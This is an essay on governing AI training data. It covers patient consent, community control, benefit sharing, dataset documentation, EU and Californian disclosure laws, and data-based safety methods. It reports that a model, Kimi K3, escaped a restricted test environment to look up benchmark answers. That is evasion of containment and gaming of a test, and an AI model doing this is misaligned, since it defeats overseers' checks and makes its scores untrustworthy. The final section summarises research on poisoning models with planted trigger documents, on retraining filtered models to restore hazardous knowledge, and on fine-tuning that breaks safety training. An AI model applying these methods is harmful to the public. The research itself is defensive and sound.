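Sharing data about patients can put their privacy at risk, unlike sharing data about proteins. NIH had to deal with this in Bridge2AI, a programme that funds four datasets for training medical AI. Clayton and colleagues explain that the projects are collecting data without a specific research question, so they can't tell people exactly what later users will do with the data.

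Two of the projects ask participants for consent. One records voices and links them to health conditions. The other, AI-READI, collects eye images, glucose readings and other data on type 2 diabetes. US rules do not require consent for the other two projects. CHoRUS combines existing records of critically ill patients from 14 healthcare centres and removes identifying details as far as is practical. CM4AI studies cell lines established decades ago.

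Access depends on the data too. Anyone can download the CM4AI data. AI-READI lets registered users download a watermarked dataset for diabetes research, but a committee must approve other uses and access to more sensitive variables. CHoRUS doesn't let anyone export its patient data, so researchers have to analyse them in its cloud system. An archive can therefore match its controls to the risk of each dataset, or of different parts of one dataset.

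Clayton and colleagues also warn against treating consent as enough. A person who agrees to share data can still be harmed by a leak, and neither of the two main US federal rules on medical privacy and research lets that person sue. Requiring consent can also make a dataset less representative. Suppose a hospital asks 1,000 patients from each of two groups, and 80% of the first group agree but only 40% of the second. The first group then makes up two thirds of the dataset but only half of the hospital's patients. A model trained on this dataset may work less well for the second group.

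Consent given years ago is a particular problem when developers find new uses for medical records. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) examines models that learn general patterns from recordings of brain activity. Developers train such a model on decades-old clinical datasets combined with data from consumer headbands, then adapt it to many tasks. A patient who agreed to an epilepsy study could hardly have foreseen this. Hanley and colleagues argue that brain data deserve more protection than text or images because they come from people's bodies and from tightly governed clinical settings.

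A model can also carry private data out of a secure environment. Someone with access to the model may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and large models sometimes reproduce parts of that data. UK Biobank's committee saw a reasonable prospect that users could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reveal those records. All of Us avoided this risk by not letting researchers take trained models off its platform, as the National Academies reported in 2025. That protects participants, but a hospital elsewhere can make little use of a model that has to stay on the platform.

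Federated learning reduces the need to move records. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends back only the model's adjusted values, which a coordinator combines. A common method gives each hospital a weight equal to its number of patients, *n*:

*combined value* = (*n*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub>) ÷ (*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>)

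If a hospital with 3,000 patients arrives at 0.8 for one of the model's values and a hospital with 1,000 arrives at 0.4, the combined value, weighted by patient count, is 0.7. AI-READI is working with Argonne National Laboratory on such a system. The method often works less well when hospitals have very different patients. It also doesn't address what the finished model might reveal.

### Data about a community

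Individual consent can't protect people who share ancestry with a participant but never joined the study. If 50 members of a small community give DNA samples and researchers link their genes to a stigmatised disease, the result affects everyone in the community.

The CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) address this problem. CARE covers who benefits from data and who decides, while FAIR covers whether people can find and use it. An archive can follow both, for example by publishing a description of a dataset while letting the community decide on requests to use it. Clayton and colleagues note that Indigenous groups have, as sovereign nations, claimed control over data about their members.

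Some technical standards now include these principles. *AI-readiness Criteria for Biomedical Data* requires each project to name a data governance chair, who supervises compliance with CARE and certifies every release. This gives a community someone to contact, but not necessarily a vote. *Connecting biospecimens and data*, which covers biobanks in low- and middle-income countries, goes beyond consultation and calls for local researchers to lead the analysis and publication of the data, so that outsiders don't take the samples and claim all the credit.

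Community control can slow research, and leaders may reject uses that many members would accept. But a community with no say may refuse to take part, and then its members will be missing from the data.

### Who should profit from public data?

Several drug companies aim to benefit from public data without publishing their own. Human Progress, reposting part of a *Nature* article, describes the AI Structural Biology Consortium, whose members include AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Sanofi and Boehringer Ingelheim. The companies plan to train a model on structures from the PDB and thousands of their own unpublished protein structures, basing it on OpenFold3, which academic researchers built from public data alone. When the consortium announced the project, it had no plans to let anyone outside the member companies use the model.

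This is legal, and it may lead to better drugs. But the exchange is one-sided, because the public paid for most of the structures and academics built the starting model, while outsiders get neither the new structures nor the new model. Federated learning would let such companies pool what they know without showing one another their structures, but the result would be no more public.

Some archives and funders ask users to return data instead of paying money. In October 2026 a British government-backed programme awarded IMU Biosciences £1.57 million to measure immune cells and other features in 80,000 UK Biobank blood samples, according to EconoTimes' *Sovereign AI Awards £1.57 Million for 80,000-Sample Immune Study* (2026). The company plans to return the results to UK Biobank for other approved researchers. A return of data is easier to arrange when an archive controls access or a funder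 pays for the work. The PDB can't require this of people who download its files.

Countries that supply genetic material have made a similar complaint about companies. The Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement, requires users to obtain consent and agree on terms for sharing the benefits. This requirement can work for a company that collects one plant in one country, but it is much harder to apply to a model trained on millions of sequences, when nobody can tell how much each one contributed.

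The UN's Cali Fund asks companies in industries that profit from genetic sequence data to contribute money for conserving nature, so it doesn't have to trace each sequence. It reserves part of the money for Indigenous peoples and local communities. But companies can use the sequences whether or not they contribute, so they have the same incentive to let others pay as research funders who share an archive.

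There is a good case for making the data free to use. Downloading data doesn't leave less for anyone else, and a fee would keep out some people who could have made good use of it, especially at small companies and poorer universities. Commercial research is also hard to separate from academic research, since universities patent discoveries and companies publish papers. NIH's data-sharing policies give qualified researchers from companies the same access as academics.

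Free data can also lead to free tools, such as AlphaFold and OpenFold. But DeepMind chose to share AlphaFold freely, and the drug companies' consortium has so far chosen not to do the same. DeepMind's choice brought Google little direct revenue and reportedly caused friction inside the company, according to Scientific American.

Free use seems the better policy for the PDB. The case for free use is weaker when people or communities gave their data for a particular purpose, because they may reasonably expect a say in who profits.

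### Data that could help someone do harm

Most access controls on biological data protect the people described in them. The National Academies note that NIH's main policies on sharing genetic data deal with human privacy, not with the possible dangers of sharing data on bacteria and viruses. A virus's genome may help someone make the virus more dangerous even if it contains no private information.

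The National Academies nevertheless concluded that restricting large amounts of biological data would more likely hinder research. They argued that risky data are hard to define because developers often can't tell which training data led a model to a particular prediction. Developers therefore can't feasibly pick out in advance the few data points that would teach a model to make a virus more harmful, while keeping those that help it design a harmless virus for delivering a vaccine. They would have to exclude whole categories of data, and the best models depend on having as much data as possible.

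Proposals from 2026 would grade biological data by risk and control access only to the small share that most increases the danger. Like the National Academies, they would keep most biological data widely available. The disagreement is over whether anyone can define the dangerous data narrowly enough to restrict it without losing much useful research.

A grading scheme could cover a type of experiment, such as one that measures which mutations help a dangerous virus spread between people. This would be easier to apply than checking individual data points for every harmful fact, but it would also cover some data that vaccine researchers need. They would need quick access, or the scheme would slow down work on defences against the same viruses.

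The tools for controlled access already exist. The National Academies doubted that All of Us was a suitable model for biological data in general, but they thought it showed how to keep data, an AI tool and everything users do with it inside one controlled environment. UK Biobank's experience suggests that such an environment needs checks on outgoing files from the first day. A repository would also have to grade hazardous data before releasing them, because it can't recall copies people have already made.

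## How are AI training datasets governed now?

Developers get most AI training data from platforms where anyone can post a dataset, from archives of the web, and from private collections that outsiders can't inspect, rather than through a repository like the PDB. The table shows who does the jobs that the wwPDB shares with its depositors.

| | Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face | Common Crawl | A leading developer's own dataset |
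|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Anyone with an account | Website owners, mostly without knowing it | Websites, business partners, users, hired experts and other AI models |
| Who checks | Mainly the uploader | Whoever uses the crawl | The developer |
| Who corrects | The uploader | Site owners can block later crawls, but old copies generally remain | The developer, out of public view |
| Who pays | Investors and paying customers | Donors | The developer |
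| Who decides | The uploader, within the company's rules | The non-profit that runs it | The developer |

Hugging Face offers uploaders a form for documenting a dataset but doesn't require them to complete it. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona et al., 2024) found many uploads with little or no documentation. Some machine learning archives are stricter. At PhysioNet, which holds medical data, editors check each new submission and may send it back if the expected metadata are missing. But PhysioNet isn't built into the software that most developers use, so fewer of them know about it.

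Common Crawl saves web pages and leaves its users to check them. Two developers who name it as a source may have trained on very different text, because each chose its own pages and filters.

Outsiders know least about the private datasets. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists web pages, material from partners, conversations with users who have not opted out, examples written by professionals, and text generated by earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI says it filters all of this for quality and safety, but gives no figures for what the filters removed or missed.

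Developers who publish their models also often disclose little about the data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the documentation of 41 publicly downloadable models against 24 criteria for disclosing how the developer pretrained them. The 27 models whose developers released little else met 5.2 criteria on average, while the 14 that came with substantial access to code and data met 16.1. None met the criterion on overlap between training and test data, so outsiders can't easily rule out such overlap.

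Disclosure also shrinks more often than it grows from one release to the next. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that the score fell in 11 and rose in six. Meta's report on its first Llama model listed each data source and its share of the training text, but its later reports gave only broader descriptions. The sample was not random, and a low score shows poor documentation, not necessarily poor data.

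### Copies that lose their documentation

The ISIC archive holds photographs of skin lesions, which researchers use to train models that detect melanoma. Its datasets come from a series of challenges held between 2016 and 2020, and anyone can download them from the archive's website. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that by May 2024, users had posted 27 related datasets on Hugging Face and 640 on Kaggle, a similar platform owned by Google. The Kaggle versions took up 2.35 terabytes, about 62 times as much as the 38 gigabytes of originals.

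Some of these copies were useful because people had cropped the images or added annotations, but others had lost their documentation. Several versions with about 13,000 downloads named no original source or licence. Other medical datasets have similar problems. One on Kaggle, titled "ACDC lung", contained heart scans, probably because a heart dataset and a lung dataset share the abbreviation ACDC.

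If someone uploads a copy of a medical image dataset without the column of patient numbers, a model trained on that copy can look better than it is. One patient may have several photographs in the dataset, and the patient numbers let developers keep them all in either the training data or the test data. Without the numbers, some patients will probably end up in both, and the model can then score well by recognising a patient's skin instead of the disease. A developer who has only the copy may not know that the column ever existed.

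A PDB file keeps its accession number when someone copies it, so a user can look up the original. Most of the popular datasets that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues examined had no permanent identifier, and many were hosted on a university's or researcher's own website. Kaggle gives each dataset a "usability" score, which counts towards its rank in search results. But a dataset can score highly even if its uploader says it will never be updated, and some uploaders describe the origin of their data only as "internet sources". The score rewards uploaders for filling in fields, much as journals that required a data statement received statements but not necessarily data.

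### Harmful images, withdrawn faces and wrong labels

In 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with their captions. Developers used it to train image generators. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset offline, and in August 2024 it released a version without the links that matched lists from child-protection organisations.

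This correction took about eight months, and it did not change the copies and models that people had already made from the old list.

Withdrawing a dataset can have even less effect. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of photographs of well-known people that it had gathered from the web to train face recognition. Kenneth Peng and colleagues reported in 2021 that researchers were still using it, and other withdrawn datasets, through copies and derived datasets. A derived dataset often has a different name, so a researcher can use the photographs without learning that Microsoft withdrew the original. The PDB keeps a public page with the date and reason for the withdrawal of Murthy's fabricated structures, but no archive kept one for MS-Celeb-1M.

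Test sets contain mistakes too. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues examined ten widely used test sets covering images, text and sound. They used software to flag items where a model confidently disagreed with the official label, then had people check those items. They found wrong labels and showed that these errors can change which model ranks highest.

Labelling errors in a test can change which model ranks first. Suppose a test has 1,000 images, 50 of them mislabelled. Model A gets 900 of the other 950 right and matches the wrong label on 30 of the 50, because its training data contained similar mistakes. It scores 93%. Model B gets 915 of the 950 right but matches only five of the wrong labels, so it scores 92%. The test ranks A first, although B is right more often.

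Northcutt's group published corrected labels, but nobody had the authority to replace the old ones everywhere. Researchers also have a reason to keep using the original test, because it lets them compare their results with earlier papers. The German Credit dataset has had the same problem since 2019.

### Forms, formats and audits

The usual remedy for poor documentation is a standard set of questions. The best known, *Datasheets for Datasets*, asks why someone made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues checked the documentation on Hugging Face and Kaggle against these questions. Uploaders most often described the contents and how they collected them. They rarely explained why they made the dataset, and usually left out how they processed it or what others should use it for.

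Datasheets are written for people, and software can't read them reliably. Croissant, a format introduced in 2024, puts much of the same information in a machine-readable file. It records the dataset's name, licence and creators, lists its files, and explains what each column means. Software could use a Croissant file to find the column of patient numbers and keep each patient's images together. Hugging Face and Kaggle support the format. But many of the documentation fields on these platforms were still empty in 2024, and a format can't supply information that the uploader left out. The PDB's data dictionary works largely because OneDep rejects deposits that lack required items.

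Provenance auditors trace a dataset back to the people who made it, rather than relying on the uploader, and record the original licence, which may differ from the one on the hosting platform. The Data Provenance Initiative has done this for many text datasets and built a tool for filtering them by licence. The work is slow because a dataset may combine several older ones, each with its own terms. Auditors also need to know what a dataset contains, so they can't audit private ones.

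### How good is a model trained on openly licensed text?

Some developers avoid much of the legal uncertainty by using only text that is out of copyright or that its owners have released for anyone to reuse. The largest such collection in 2025 was the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including books, computer code, patents and transcripts of videos. *The Common Pile v0.1* describes two years of work by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and about a dozen partners.

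*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes how a program searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with an open licence. The program also picked up pages where the licence covered only a photograph, so the team checked the 1,000 domains with the most text by hand and kept only those whose entire content was openly licensed. The team also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand to avoid "license laundering", in which someone puts an open licence on someone else's work.

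The team then trained Comma, a language model with seven billion adjustable values, on one trillion tokens (fragments of text). On more than half of the tests, it beat models of the same size that other developers had trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. It was especially good at computer code and academic knowledge, and weaker at everyday common sense, perhaps because the Common Pile has few personal blogs or hobby pages.

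The comparison was fair but easy, since the other models dated from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a newer model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. In a separate experiment, the team trained identical small models on several datasets. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of unlicensed web text, scored highest on most tests, but the model trained on the Common Pile scored highest on the two that cover academic knowledge.

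These results suggest that using only openly licensed text lowers quality somewhat, and that the shortage of such text is the bigger problem. To train Comma on two trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens.

A later paper, *Anchored Decoding* (2026), describes a method that uses TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained entirely on the Common Pile, to reduce the copyright risk of other language models. TinyComma did better on standard language tests than other open models of about its size. With this method, a company could use openly licensed text to make a stronger model safer to deploy, even if there isn't enough of that text to train one from scratch.

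### What the law makes developers publish

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including developers who give their models away, to publish a summary of the model's training content. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

Developers must describe their training data using a template from the European Commission. They must give the amount of text, images, audio and video in broad ranges, name large public datasets, and describe private datasets, user data and text generated by other models. They must also explain how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that developers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Small companies must list the top 5% or 1,000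 domains, whichever is fewer.

Even a complete summary leaves out a lot. The highest range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so a developer that used 11 trillion gives the same answer as one that used 100 trillion. If a company scraped five million domains, it would name 500,000 of them, and the owners of the other 4.5 million could not tell whether it had used their work. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such laws also fail to reveal the practices and standards behind a dataset. A developer can state that it removed illegal content without explaining how it decided what was illegal.

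The Commission could not enforce the rule during its first year, and few developers followed it. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found four summaries and a Microsoft document that resembled one. The search found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order changes. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July, four days earlier, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. By early December *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that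 seemed to need one but had none.

Enforcement doesn't account for the whole increase, because more models had come out by then and the researchers had had longer to search. But the timing fits what happened with journals' data rules, where authors supplied data once someone could stop them from publishing without it.

The summaries that developers did publish often gave little detail. The Lab has given 64 of them two grades from A+ to F, one for transparency and one for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. Pleias, a small French developer, got the highest grades for both. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta got higher than a C+ for transparency or a C for usefulness. In the template's section for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists only categories, such as "legal and government resources". The only public dataset it names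 is Common Crawl.

The highest grades went mostly to developers with less to hide. Bria, for example, trains its image models only on licensed material, so it has little to disclose in its summary. The grades also depend on which questions the researchers considered most important.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened complaint and whistleblower channels, through which outsiders can report a false or missing summary. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered copyright, safety and cybersecurity. The Office will need staff to check the answers, and its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement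 starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

California's own disclosure law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires AI developers to provide only a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics that include the sources or owners of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law as a violation of free speech. A judge refused to suspend it in March, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

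Disclosures under the two laws can be hard to reconcile. In its Californian disclosure, OpenAI states that it began collecting data around 2018. Its European summary for GPT-6 Astra dates the start of collection for crawled data to about March 2013, before the company existed. There may be a good explanation, such as OpenAI later obtaining older crawls, but a reader can't tell from either document.

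### Why developers keep their data secret

Copyright is the most obvious reason for a company not to list its training sources, because the list would give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that newspapers and other publishers were still bringing new cases in November.

Secrecy about training data can decide a copyright case, because owners can hardly show that a company used their work if only the company knows what it used. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court. The advisory *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) treated the questions about training as hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles.

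Developers reply that training is legal anyway. In September 2026 the US Justice Department supported them, telling a New York court that training is fair use (Constantin, 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*). If the courts agree, developers will have less to fear from disclosure. But how a company obtained its copies can still matter. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on books was fair use for Anthropic, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The court approved the final settlement in that case on 20 July 2026, according to *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026). EU law lets developers copy text for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out, and owners who opt out need to know whether developers respected that choice.

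Some objections are about the work involved. A California bill, AB 412, would require developers to list the registered copyrighted works they use. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues on Techdirt that this is practically impossible, since the US Copyright Office has no list of works that software can search. He also expects the requirement to favour the largest companies. His first argument is convincing against a list of works, but much less so against a list of web addresses, which a crawler has to record anyway.

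Developers also worry about competitors. xAI has argued in court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California's lawyers reply that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret that the law would make it publish. The Common Pile's team trained a separate small model on each large source and gave more weight to the sources whose models did well. A rival who knew only the names of the sources would still have to do that work. This suggests that developers have a better case for keeping their proportions and filters secret than for hiding their sources.

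A third reason is misuse. Anyone could have used LAION-5B to find illegal images. A list of the sites a developer relies on could also help someone plant text there to corrupt the next model. These are good reasons not to publish everything. But Thiel could find the abuse images because LAION-5B was public, and outsiders cannot run the same search on a private dataset. Developers could let approved researchers examine private datasets in a secure environment, as health archives do. The Commission can already demand documents that the public never sees.

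## Would verified public datasets make AI safer?

Developers could use verified data to keep corrupted documents out of training, leave out hazardous knowledge, and add examples of good conduct. Public records of safety tests and failures could also help outside researchers find problems that a developer missed or did not disclose. Experiments support all three training uses, though mostly on models far smaller than the ones companies sell. The case for public records rests mainly on examples.

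### How few corrupted documents it takes

Someone who plants text on the web can influence a model that later trains on it, an attack known as data poisoning. Earlier researchers assumed an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

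Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into the training data. The documents were designed to make the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase and otherwise behave normally, a harmless fault that was easy to measure. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to cause the fault, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, too, the number of corrupted examples mattered far more than their share, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

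Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a fault would survive the safety training that developers normally add after pretraining. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the fault. The study shows that a bigger dataset gives little protection by itself, but it does not show that someone could corrupt a commercial model this way.

Random spot checks are unlikely to catch a small number of corrupted documents. If a dataset has 100 million documents and 250 are corrupted, someone who reads 10,000 at random has about a one in 40 chance of seeing even one corrupted document. Checking where documents came from works better, but only if developers drop the ones they can't trace. If they trace 99% and keep the rest, a million untraced documents remain, and an attacker will try to place corrupted documents among them.

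*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) recommends cryptographic signatures and provenance tracking. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file. It shows who supplied the file and that nobody has changed it since, so it would expose an altered copy on a hosting platform. But a dishonest supplier can sign fabricated data. Murthy deposited his fabricated protein structures under his own name, so a signature would only have confirmed that they were his.

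The National Academies want provenance records to list the AI tools used to make the data as well as the supplier, and to link each model to the data it was trained on. A developer who found a corrupted batch could then identify every affected model, including any trained on another model's output.

Most pretraining text comes from places where nobody keeps provenance records. Wikipedia is a well-run source, but it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern pretraining collection, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). Provenance checks are more practical for fine-tuning data, because named people often write it. Fine-tuning data also needs these checks, because attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply it, as Souly and colleagues point out.

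A shared dataset is also a more attractive target for attackers. Three of the studies described below included two public collections of safety examples, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, in their training data. One corrupted release could have affected all three, though outsiders might notice corruption in a public file.

### Leaving hazardous material out

When a developer publishes a model's weights (its learned parameters), anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous material. The researchers, mostly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, focused on biology that could be relevant to weapons.

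The researchers first searched every document for technical terms linked to biological threats. About 92% of the pretraining documents had few or none of these terms and were kept without further review. The strictest filter removed all the others. A milder version used a small model to check the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored those that seemed harmless, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters.

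The team tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is fairly harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version of the test that did not show the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

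The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by methods applied after pretraining. Even fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid one of those methods, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models.

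Filtered models still did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool could look up what had been filtered out of its training data. Combining filtering with circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked against retraining and supplied text together.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not a large amount for a determined attacker. They think obtaining good material would be harder, since the documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. For the same reason, they did not publish the documents their filter removed. A public archive can therefore share the filter and the filtered dataset, but it would need graded access for the rest.

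The Chinese company Moonshot had less success removing hacking skills. It removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on the company's own test, the released version solved 81% of tasks and a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%.

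Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot cut both security-related text and security exercises but kept general programming tasks. Without this removal, the new model would have been 57.2 points better than K3, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Most of the remaining skill probably comes from general programming ability, because someone who can find and fix a fault in a program knows much of what is needed to exploit it. If so, a developer could remove the rest only by making the model worse at the work customers pay for.

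Another possible explanation is that the filter missed some material. The new model also presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with more training. Moonshot therefore did not test filtering from the start, which O'Brien and colleagues did test.

Still, the two cases suggest that filtering can remove precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but is much less effective against a skill that a model can learn from ordinary material.

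### Adding examples of good conduct

Language models' pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, including novels and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's data. For two others, they added documents written by language models, making up about 1% of the training text, in which an AI facing a high-stakes choice behaved either badly or well.

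The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that the AI would deceive people, seek power or otherwise act against its developers' intentions. The extra documents described situations like those in some of the scenarios, but the team wrote none for the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

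| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| The usual web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Usual text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Usual text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it also worked on questions the documents had not covered. But the ordinary model's 45% is close to the 50% that random guessing would give, so the model may have had little preference either way rather than a bad one.

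The difference persisted after post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Adding the good examples lowered average scores on seven general tests by two to four percentage points. Developers may not need to retrain models from scratch, because adding the examples in the last 1% of training gave most of the benefit.

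These results call for caution. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The team trained each model only once, because a run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip. It also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Leading developers now use this heavily, and Moonshot's results show how much a model can change during it. No one knows whether the effect of the good examples would survive such training. The examples also failed to prevent a known problem in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

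Smaller experiments have looked at ordinary harmful requests instead. The developers of SafeLM, a public model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained it on web pages they had rewritten to be safer and on examples of refusals. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Can Native Safety Travel?* that it stays safer than an ordinary model after fine-tuning on school mathematics, but it is also much less capable.

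The researchers used SafeLM as a teacher for an ordinary model, the student. The student answered prompts from SafeLM's training data, and the researchers adjusted it to choose each next word more as SafeLM would. Later fine-tuning on mathematics raised the share of successful attacks against the student by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a model that had only the usual safety training. The student averaged 48% on tests of general ability, while SafeLM averaged 27%. The method also worked on models with three and eight billion parameters, so a public safety dataset can be useful to developers who can't afford to repeat the original pretraining.

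O'Brien and colleagues got a less favourable result when they attacked versions of SafeLM. Filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Safety training of this kind may therefore hold up better under benign changes to the model than under deliberate attacks.

### Evidence for outside researchers

Public data can also improve safety without being used to train a model. For example, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability shortly after its release in July. They used a Carnegie Mellon University test based on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder. K3 was far behind the leading American models but ahead of other open models, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The same test can be used on any company's model, whereas the figures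 from K3's developer, Moonshot, come from a test that outsiders can't repeat.

Shared models have already saved researchers work. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, and Tice and colleagues used the unfiltered one as their ordinary model instead of paying to pretrain another. Tice and colleagues have published their own models, documents and questions in turn. The public safety examples they used for post-training dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for toxic content, so they call for open datasets about deception and other ways an AI system might escape control.

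Records of failures could be useful too. Constantin reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A public record of the model version, the restrictions and how K3 got past them would let other developers check their own systems for the same weakness, though some details might have to be withheld until those developers had fixed it.

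There is little direct evidence that incident records prevent later failures, and they can mislead. A developer with 20 recorded incidents may have a worse system than one with two, or may look harder for incidents and report them more honestly. The Protein Data Bank avoids this problem by running the same checks on every structure. The closest equivalent for AI is a standard set of tests that someone other than the developer runs on every model.

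### Safe data, unsafe model

A dataset could be "verified" in all four senses and still produce a dangerous model. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in an invented medical world, which let the researchers control all of a small model's training data. The model learned what each drug did, including its harmful effects. It was supposed to warn people about side effects but refuse to say which drug would cause a particular injury.

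The researchers removed every statement that named an injury and then a drug that causes it. The model still worked out the answers by reversing what it had learned about drugs' side effects. It refused direct requests, but after harmless fine-tuning it gave harmful answers 43% of the time. Rewriting the dangerous statements as warnings did no better, with harmful answers 62% of the time. Removing every mention of harmful effects almost solved the problem, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%. The same difficulty led the National Academies to doubt that anyone could identify risky biological data in advance.

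Li and colleagues' own remedy is to add labels to the data. After each short passage, a separate program inserts the label "safe" or "unsafe". The model learns to label its own writing in the same way and to stop when it produces an "unsafe" label. In the invented world, this cut harmful answers after fine-tuning to 2% without lowering accuracy. It also made a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on real text more resistant to several kinds of attack.

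This is the best available reply to the objection, but it is incomplete. The labels teach a model to notice and stop harmful output but don't remove the underlying knowledge, and the evidence comes from small models. No method of checking data can rule out that a capable model will infer something harmful from true and harmless statements, so someone has to test the model as well.

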